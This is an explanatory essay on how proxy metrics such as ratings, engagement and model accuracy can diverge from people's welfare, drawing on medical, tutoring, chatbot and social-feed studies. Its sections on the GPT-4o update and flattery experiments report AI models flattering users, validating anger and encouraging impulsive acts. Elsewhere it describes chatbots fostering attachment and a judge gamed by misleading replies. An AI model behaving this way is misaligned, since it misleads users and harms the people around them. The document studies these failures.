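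On its own, a model that read the whole scenario nearly always named a relevant condition. Much of that was gone by the end of a conversation:

| Stage | Share of cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model mentions it while talking to a participant | About 69% |
| Participant names it in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

People in the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people using a chatbot, so a little under half of the control group named one. The models alone identified the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using them did so at most 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

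The first loss happened because a model has only the information the user types. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

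The second loss was larger. The model suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the model's suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants were barely able to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

The models' own scores would not have helped anyone choose between them either. Llama 3 named a relevant condition in 99.2% of direct tests and Command R+ in 90.8%. In conversation, Command R+ mentioned one slightly more often than Llama 3 (73.2% against 67.0%), but its users named the fewest relevant conditions of any group. The differences in conversation and among users are small enough to be due to chance, but nothing in the study supports the assumption that a more accurate model leaves its user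 better informed.

Bean and colleagues also tried two tests without human users, and neither predicted the results with real people. One used 236 medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its human users succeeded. The other was a simulation in which GPT-4o played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and the scenarios they found easy were not the ones real people found easy. They also varied far too little, choosing the right course of action either every time or never in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario. Tutoring research may have the same problem because it relies heavily on simulated students.

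Testing with real people would not have cost much more. Twenty participants would have been enough to expose the gap, and at the study's fee of £2.25 each, they would have cost £45. If participants had done as well as the models alone, the chance of 14 or fewer successes in 20 conversations would have been below one in a thousand. At the rate Bean and colleagues found, 20 conversations would produce about seven successes on average. Showing that the chatbots did worse than a search engine would have taken roughly 200 responses in each group.

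The participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or panic. The models date from 2024. Newer ones would probably do better when tested without users, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether that would help users or only widen the gap between how the models do alone and how people do with them. Choosing the right kind of care is also only one step towards getting well.

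### Clinical support and patients' recovery

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gives AI advice to clinicians, who can judge it better than most patients can. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during a visit. A green mark means no concerns. The clinician can open or ignore the advice behind a yellow mark, but has to acknowledge a red one before the visit continues.

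*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to a tool called AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. Clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment, which is about seven fewer treatment errors in every 100 visits.

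Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group weren't feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Around 60% of patients have no outcome recorded, and Korom and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory.

The physicians saw only the notes, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in errors came from a change in care. In the notes, a clinician who listens to a patient's chest but doesn't record it looks the same as one who never listened. By the end of the study, notes in the AI group were typically 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. But the physicians also found fewer inappropriate medicines in the AI group, which longer notes alone wouldn't easily explain.

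Penda's managers used their own proxy, the share of visits whose last alert was still red. They sent each clinician with the tool their share and their rank among colleagues. The share fell to 20% for these clinicians and stayed around 40% for those without the tool. For treatment, the proxy agreed fairly well with the physicians, who found errors in 68% of visits that ended on red, 54% on yellow and 34% on green. For the choice of tests, they found errors in 29%, 33% and 31% respectively, so managers could not use a red alert to predict whether the physicians would find a mistake there.

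Korom and colleagues also had AI models rate the notes. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the gap, because clinicians had revised their notes to satisfy one OpenAI model and another OpenAI model then rated them. The gap could also arise because the physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (κ was 0.22 for treatment), and random disagreement of this kind shrinks a measured effect. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians on the panel.

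A later trial was designed to measure what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes treatment failure as events such as death or unresolved symptoms.

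Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the raw percentages aren't a fair comparison. WEMU reports the adjusted figure, describing it as "a 23% decrease in treatment failures".

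In absolute terms, the estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. So the tool probably didn't do much harm, and it may have done some good. By the standard a tutoring firm would set for its exam, this result doesn't settle whether Penda's bridge assumption holds.

The proxy improved again in this trial. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits had 71% higher odds of rating the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But the researchers found no such gain in the particular treatments they examined. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38 °C, clinicians made the right decision about antibiotics, including when to withhold them, for 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure didn't improve either. One reason may be that clinicians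 didn't always act on the advice. Of 1,000 red alerts reviewed, they followed 195 fully, 573 in part and 232 not at all.

The headline of the University of Birmingham's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, describes the proxy and leaves out the main outcome. The statement itself is more careful and says that the findings need checking in richer countries, where the standard of care is already high.

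Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told WEMU that treatment failures are "just too rare in primary care" and that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial that large could detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.8%. This calculation ignores that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026), a systematic review, also describes the effects of such tools on patient outcomes as uncertain.

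### Spending as a stand-in for need

American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so many systems use a commercial algorithm to pick the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used one that predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

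The algorithm predicted cost equally well for both groups, but cost was a poor measure of how ill patients were. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients.

This can happen even when the predictions are perfect. Suppose patients in one group cost $2,000 a year for each chronic illness, and patients in another group cost $1,200 because they struggle to get appointments. If the programme admits anyone whose predicted cost is at least $6,000, patients in the first group need three illnesses to get in, while those in the second need five. If it instead admitted anyone with at least four illnesses, the same rule would apply to both groups.

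A more accurate predictor of spending could even be a worse guide to patients' health needs. Adding each patient's distance from a clinic to the model might improve its cost predictions, but it would do so by giving remote patients lower scores. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits Obermeyer's case to study how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a programme finds.

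Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Changing what the algorithm predicted, so that it no longer relied on future cost alone, reduced the bias by 84%, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. These figures describe who would be selected but not how much the extra care would help them, and the sickest patients don't always benefit most.

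*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that the finding came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version. Other researchers have since used the case to test new methods. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, with equal numbers of Black and white patients, to compare chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs as prediction targets. This small sample was enough to identify the least biased of the three.

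Algorithms of this general kind remain common. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023), an organisation that pays for health care said it used them in "almost every aspect of our business", including care management. It is unclear from the quotation what those algorithms predict.

### Which link broke

The tests that would have caught these problems differ a good deal in price:

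| Case | Proxy | Where the link to welfare broke | Cheapest useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | Practice score with AI | Success didn't carry over once the AI was gone | A short unaided quiz, also given to students who never had the AI |
| Medical advice | Model's accuracy alone | Users left out symptoms and couldn't pick out the right suggestions | Twenty real users and a scenario with a known answer |
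| Clinical support | Errors in the notes | Not known, as any effect on recovery is too small or too rare to detect | A check of prescriptions and tests, which still leaves recovery open |
| Allocation of care | Predicted spending | Poor access lowered spending among people who were just as ill | A comparison of how ill Black and white patients with the same score are |

In three of the four cases, the firm or the health system could have found the fault in days by studying a few dozen people or checking records it already held. These tests needed no new statistical methods, only a measurement of the outcome the proxy stood in for, among the people it was meant to help.

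Penda is the exception, and its difficulty is likely to be common among products that help a little with problems that usually go away by themselves. A trial could need fewer people if it chose patients who are more likely to do badly. If treatment failed for 10% of them instead of 2%, and the tool reduced failures by the same proportion, the required sample would fall from 139,000 people to about 26,000. The result would apply to sicker patients and might not hold for the rest.

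Even a clear result on exams or recovery would cover only part of welfare. Bastani's exam couldn't show whether students came to like mathematics more or dread it less. A 14-day follow-up can miss benefits as well as harms. WEMU reported on a four-month-old boy in Nairobi who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. The tool prompted his clinician, Vyonne Njeri, to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. Njeri says that without the prompt he "would have just gone home". If his cold had then cleared up within two weeks, the visit would have counted as a success in the trial.

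Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of their welfare. Korom and colleagues found that 12.3% of patients who had received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere after their visit, compared with 7.9% of those who had received an inappropriate one. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, but they think the difference reflects whether patients felt they had got the medicine they needed. The second group did better if welfare means getting what they wanted, but probably worse if it depends on their health, or on what they would have wanted had they known what the drug would do. A clinic that judged itself by how few patients went elsewhere would have learned to prescribe inappropriate medicines.

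## Chat assistants and social feeds as test cases

Firms often judge chat assistants and social feeds by whether people approve of them and come back. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumption behind this as the belief that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable proxy for what benefits them and society over time. This assumption is harder to test than those behind a tutor or a medical tool, because a chat has no exam at the end and people disagree about what counts as time well spent online. Researchers have measured loneliness, mood, willingness to make up after a quarrel, and what people say they want, and these measures can give conflicting results.

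### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

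OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

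Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main signal scores a frank reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while a signal based on users' approval scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the approval signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the frank reply scores higher overall as long as w is below 0.375. Starting from w = 0, a change that adds 0.2 to w leaves the frank reply ahead. A second such change brings w to 0.4, and the flattering reply then scores higher, 0.78 to 0.76.

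Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and none of the tests required for a launch measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

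The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage, so it checked for much the same kind of approval that training had just rewarded. Testing the bridge assumption would have required measuring an outcome that flattery doesn't inflate.

OpenAI published no figures on the size of the test or the rise in approval. It described its explanation as an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolated the thumbs signal. It also did not measure whether users were worse off. The case is good evidence that positive ratings can accompany behaviour the developer considers harmful, but it does not show how much harm the behaviour did. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over concerns like the testers', even when A/B tests look good.

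### Flattering answers and quarrels

Experiments on flattery come closer to measuring its effects on people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested how common it is. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is to blame for a quarrel. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

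The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. For a random half, the chatbot endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do. For the others, it didn't. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7:

| Measure | Flattering chatbot compared with the other (95% interval) |
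|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

A developer choosing between these two chatbots by ratings or expected return visits would pick the one that left people less willing to apologise. Some evidence suggests a difference in behaviour as well as intentions. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received unflattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory.

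People may not notice that they are being flattered. Participants frequently described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In another of the experiments, 801 people read replies written by AI, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less, but flattery influenced their judgement just as much.

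The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people often read "neutral" replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people less willing to reconcile and how much came from criticism making them more willing. This matters little to a developer choosing between the two chatbots, because in either case the higher-rated one is worse at getting people to reconcile.

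It is less clearly worse for the user's welfare. An apology usually benefits its recipient first. Cheng and colleagues didn't follow participants to find out whether their quarrels ended or whether they were happier a month later. In the live chats, no crowd had judged who was to blame, so some of the people who grew more confident may have been right. Someone who keeps apologising to a bullying partner might be better off with a chatbot that takes her side. The results give good reason to distrust ratings of advice about conflicts, but a hedonist, for example, could reject the measure of welfare used.

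### Companionship over four weeks

A single conversation can't show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot every day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

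In the revised version of the study, the assigned conditions had no significant effects on these outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more dependent on it. The study didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so this second finding doesn't show that heavy use made people lonely. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but that doesn't account for events during the study. For example, someone's relationship might end in the second week, after which they become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more.

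The first version of the study, from March 2025, reported that both voices left people slightly less lonely than text did, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. These figures came from comparing people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. That comparison is risky because the assigned version affected how long people used the chatbot, which averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who spends six minutes a day on text is therefore an unusually keen user, and keen users may be lonelier.

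The trial also gives a small direct test of engagement as a proxy. Switching from text to the engaging voice raised daily use by 42% and had no detectable effect on loneliness. But an extra 1.8 minutes a day is a weak intervention, and the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

In a later and larger trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's personality by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. A multiplier, λ, set the vector's strength. The model was cold and formal at −1, while at +1 it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and behaved as if it were invested in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British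 adults to one of five strengths, and the participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The table compares the versions that sought a relationship (λ above 0) with those that avoided one (λ below 0):

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, from 0 to 100 | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was, from 0 to 100 | +0.2 (could easily be chance) |
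| Sadness when conversations ended, from 0 to 100 | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future, from 0 to 100 | +5.8 |
| Emotional health, in standard deviations | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health, in standard deviations | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Engagement ratings failed as a proxy for emotional health in this trial, and the narrow intervals make the result more informative than most null results. If friendlier chatbots improved the average user's emotional health by more than a twentieth of a standard deviation in a month, the trial would probably have detected it. For the same reason, they probably didn't do the average user much harm.

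The ratings depended heavily on when they were collected. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others. By the twentieth, the lead had fallen to 4 points because people had tired of them and warmed to the more formal ones. Developers usually collect ratings after single conversations, when the advantage is largest. Waiting a month would have removed most of the exaggeration, but the relationship-seeking versions would still have scored higher on a quality that brought no measurable gain in health.

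Attachment grew while the appeal faded. Sadness at the end of conversations rose from week to week, and rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they consider a sign of dependency. That percentage is hard to interpret because sorting people by whether two noisy trends go up or down will put some in this group by chance. The comparison between versions is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

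Appeal and attachment both peaked at a λ of about 0.5, and the median model released in 2025 behaved like a model with a λ of 0.28. Tuning such a model on ratings would therefore tend to make people more attached to it, at least until it reached a λ of about 0.5.

The trial also assigned topics at random. After a month, people who discussed personal and emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed British politics. Compared with 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once, the political group had improved and the emotional group hadn't changed. This suggests the emotional group missed a benefit more than it was harmed, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to have one conversation or a month of them.

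### What people want from a feed

A social feed relies even more heavily on attention, because people seldom rate individual posts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's (now X's) ranking algorithm showed people with what those people said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected about ten posts from each of 806 users' personalised timelines, and the ten most recent posts from accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about both sets, including whether they wanted to see posts like these.

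Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm picked expressed anger, compared with 52% of the most recent ones, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they didn't prefer these posts to the most recent political ones. Across all posts, though, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so an average over the whole feed would have hidden the proxy's failure on politics.

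Stated preferences have faults of their own. People may tell a researcher they want more serious posts than they would enjoy. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked posts by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but users also saw less criticism of their own side. Such a feed might make each user happier but leave them worse informed as voters.

### The price of leaving Facebook

Paying people to leave a platform gives two measures of its value to them: the price they ask and how they feel after leaving. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, used this method. Before the US elections of November 2018, the researchers asked Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was $100 and the mean was $180. The researchers then randomly divided the people who asked for $102 or less into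 a group paid to deactivate and a control group, and compared the two.

Those who left gained about an hour a day. They spent some of it watching television alone and some with friends and family. An index of their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, or about 0.2 points on a 0 to 10 scale where answers have a standard deviation of 2. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views.

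These results conflict because people demanded about $3.60 for each hour off Facebook, which suggests they expected to be worse off without it, but then reported feeling slightly better. An economist who trusts people's choices would say that the price measures everything they value about Facebook, while a well-being survey measures only part of it. Users may want to keep up with the news and hear about a cousin's baby even if it doesn't make them happier. On this reading, Facebook is worth a great deal to its users, and a gain of 0.09 in mood and satisfaction is too small to outweigh that value.

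The other reading is that people misjudged what leaving would be like, or that habit inflated the price they asked. Some of their later behaviour supports this. Those who had left asked for less money to stay away for another four weeks, and weeks after the experiment they still used Facebook's app about a fifth less than the control group. If the original price had reflected a settled and accurate judgement, a month away shouldn't have changed it. But the price fell only modestly, so people still placed most of the original value on Facebook after a month without it.

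The two measures also cover somewhat different people, because the well-being result leaves out everyone who asked for more than $102. Those users may have had the most to lose.

The price can also mislead because leaving alone is different from leaving together. In a 2023 working paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that university students wanted an average of $59 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed. But they were willing to pay an average of $28 to have everyone deactivate it, themselves included. A student can therefore be better off using TikTok than being the only one without it and still wish it didn't exist, but time spent on the app would reveal only the first.

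### A model of impulsive choice

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan explain how people can use a platform more but benefit from it less. In their model, each person has an impulsive side, which responds only to the next item, and a reflective side, which considers whether continuing is worth the time. The person continues whenever the next item tempts the impulsive side, and the reflective side decides only when it doesn't.

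A stripped-down version with made-up numbers fits Mara, who watches clips at night and regrets them in the morning. Suppose she opens the app to see one clip from a friend, which is worth 6 units to her on reflection, and every clip she watches costs her 1 unit of time. After each clip, the next one grabs her with probability p. If it doesn't, she leaves. She watches 1/(1 − p) clips on average, so a visit is worth

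6 − 1/(1 − p)

| Chance that the next clip grabs her | Clips per visit | Value of the visit on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | +4 |
| 80% | 5 | +1 |
| 90% | 10 | −4 |

An A/B test of the change from 50% to 80% would show viewing more than doubling. Mara's benefit would fall by three-quarters, but she would still have reason to open the app, so the firm wouldn't lose her. At 90%, each visit makes her worse off. If she realises this, she deletes the app and her viewing drops to zero, but if she keeps expecting to watch only a clip or two, she comes back every night.

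Viewing can also rise for good reasons. If the app offered five clips that were each worth 2 units to Mara and never grabbed her, she would watch all five by choice and gain 5 units. The firm would record five clips a visit, as it does when the chance of being grabbed is 80% and she gains 1 unit. The firm can't tell the two cases apart from the number of clips alone, so it needs other evidence, such as what Mara says the next morning or whether she accepts an offer to limit her time.

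The model counts only the reflective side's view as welfare, which a hedonist would dispute.

*Digital Addiction* (2022), by Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, estimates that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. They followed about 2,000 Android users for several months, paying some to cut down for a while and giving some a tool for limiting their own future use. The 31% estimate depends on their model of habit and temptation. The evidence that people wanted limits comes directly from the experiment, in which those with the tool cut their use of the targeted apps by about 16%, although nothing obliged them to set a limit.

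### Where approval and benefit went together

By the same estimate, more than two-thirds of social media use has nothing to do with poor self-control. Engagement isn't always a bad sign, and it may track welfare most of the time even though it sometimes fails to.

One of the clearest successes for a chatbot comes from therapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression, a much larger improvement than in the control group. Users spent an average of about six hours with Therabot and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist. But the control group was on a waiting list and got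 no chatbot, so the trial doesn't show that the features users liked were the ones that reduced their symptoms, and a friendlier version might have earned higher ratings while helping less.

Long-term retention can also be a better guide than short-term engagement. In 2022, Facebook's analysts described an experiment in which they sent people far fewer notifications. Visits fell at first, so the change would have looked like a failure in a test lasting a few weeks. Over about a year, visits recovered and then rose above their earlier level, and people were also more satisfied. This fits the model of impulsive choice, because a notification prompts an immediate visit, while coming back a year later is more often a considered decision.

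Large trials of social media have also found only small harms. In a study with Meta before the 2020 American election, Allcott and colleagues paid about 20,000 Facebook users and 16,000 Instagram users to take part, and randomly chose some to stay off for six weeks. Compared with people who stayed off for only one week, their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, or roughly a tenth of a point on the same 0 to 10 scale. These figures don't support the claim that maximising engagement has made the typical user miserable, though an average can hide people who suffer badly, and a tenth of a point across a billion users is a lot of unhappiness.

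Denton and colleagues argue that optimising chatbots for momentary satisfaction can weaken people's skills and relationships. But they also cite evidence that companion chatbots reduce chronic loneliness among people who already have a moderate social network, and that rehearsing a difficult conversation with AI can make people more confident in the real one. Their paper reviews other people's research and doesn't estimate how often the long-term harms outweigh these benefits.

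### The charge of paternalism

A firm that discounts its users' ratings puts its own view of what is good for them above their own choices. Laukkonen and colleagues, who want AI to promote flourishing, acknowledge that such a system could contain hidden assumptions about the good life and push people towards a narrow set of values, with kindness as the justification.

The charge has force because the evidence of harm is limited. A lonely man who enjoys a warm chatbot could point out that warmth did not measurably harm the average participant's health in Kirk's trial. He might ask why a company should make his evenings duller just because the chatbot hasn't made him healthier. If welfare means satisfying informed preferences, and he still wants the chatbot after reading the results, he has good grounds for saying it makes his life better.

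But ratings are a poor record of what people choose. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to one kind reply hasn't asked for an assistant that flatters them, and users had no say in how much weight the ratings should have. The company conceded in its first post on the withdrawal that a single default can't suit the preferences of 500 million people. A firm has to pick some default, and if it follows the ratings, it is still deciding for its users.

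Reducing flattery to protect someone other than the user isn't paternalism either, because the firm doesn't have to claim to know what is good for the user. In the experiments on flattery, the person who didn't get an apology had no say in which chatbot the other person consulted.

For harms that fall on the user alone, Laukkonen and colleagues propose "consented guidance", where people authorise a system to help align their current behaviour with their longer-term goals. The time limits in *Digital Addiction* are a modest example. Mara could set one at breakfast for the following night, and the app would enforce her own decision. If she never set one, that would be some evidence that she minds the late nights less than she says.

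Consent is harder to interpret when the product changes what people want. In Kirk's trial, participants who used a relationship-seeking chatbot for four weeks wanted AI companionship more than those who used a more distant one. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. A user choosing a chatbot's personality after a year with a warm one may choose warmth partly because of that year. A firm can reduce this problem by asking new users first, or by letting people try a more formal version for a few weeks before they decide. The second option would test the formal version more fairly, since participants in the trial came to like it more over the month.

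## Checking the assumption after release

A bridge assumption that has passed its test can later become false for several reasons. One is that a product can change what its users want, as the warm chatbots did.

The effect of a change can also shift as users get used to it. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom agreed that the size of an effect often shifts after the first few days. For example, a change to badges at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. Short trials also include too many heavy users and leave out people who join later.

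Developers also keep optimising after release. The tutoring firm tested practice scores from 60% to 80%, so its result doesn't cover a tutor that reaches 85%. Even within the tested range, new changes may differ in kind from those tested. One of the experts gave the example of a firm that finds engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, and then starts sending people a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement goes up, but it may no longer predict day-60 engagement, because the original relationship came from people who returned for their own reasons.

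The rule for releasing changes without an A/B test depends on new changes being similar to the recorded ones. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in his paper. A team that has learned which changes its AI judge scores highly is probably no longer making changes similar to the recorded ones.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which deals with the reliability of systems built from several AI agents, attaches a scope to every certificate. The scope specifies the mix of tasks, the model versions and how the models are connected, and the certificate no longer applies if any of these changes. A bridge validation result could include a similar scope.

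### Why the remaining trials can't reveal a breakdown

A firm that follows the release rule stops learning about the changes it releases untested. In the customer-support example, these are the changes that raise the proxy by about 3 points or more.

Suppose a team discovers a style of reply that leads the judge to mark a ticket as resolved when the customer's problem remains. Changes that use this style score 4 points higher and go straight to customers, and nobody measures their effect on the resolution rate. Changes that score 1 or 2 points higher still go to trial, and their results can look the same as last year's.

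More careful analysis of those trials wouldn't show how many of the untested releases fail. Schultzberg proves that the trial data are compatible with any failure rate among them, from 0% to 100%.

He also simulated a breakdown in the link between the proxy and the outcome. In each round, teams proposed 150 changes and the firm released about 19 without a trial. Before the breakdown, about 5.6% of these releases did no good. From the seventh round on, each point of a change's true effect on the proxy beyond 2 points lowered the outcome instead of raising it. The failure rate among untested releases rose to 31%, or about six bad releases a round, although the rule was meant to keep it to at most 10%.

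Some of the affected changes still went to trial because noise in the proxy test gave them middling scores. But a statistical monitor of the remaining trials detected the breakdown in only 1.7% of simulations.

### Audit experiments

The remedy is to test a random sample of the releases that would otherwise go untested. In these audit experiments, most users get the change at once and a small random group keeps the old version for a while, so the release isn't delayed. Selecting the releases at random matters because a team that chose its own audits would tend to choose the changes it was proud of.

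With audits of 40% of the untested releases, the monitor noticed the simulated breakdown 96% of the time:

| What the monitor watched | Noticed the breakdown | False alarm before it |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining A/B tests only | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| Audits of 40% of untested releases | 96% | 2.5% |

It typically took 3.5 rounds, which is more than 500 proposed changes. A firm that makes 200 changes a year would need over two and a half years to get through that many.

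Small firms find this even harder, as a rough calculation with illustrative figures (not Schultzberg's) shows. Suppose a firm makes 200 changes a year, releases 14% of them (28) untested, and audits one in five of those, or about six. If the share of untested releases that are harmful doubles from 10% to 20%, the expected number of harmful releases among those audited rises only from about 0.6 to about 1.1. The chance that none of six audited releases is harmful is 53% before the change and still 26% after it, so a year in which the audits find no harm is only weak reassurance.

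The firm would need 70 to 80 audits to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling with a test at the usual 5% significance level. That would take about 13 years at this rate, or nearly three years if it audited every untested release. Pooling several years' audits helps, but if the relationship stopped holding halfway through, the earlier audits will partly mask the change.

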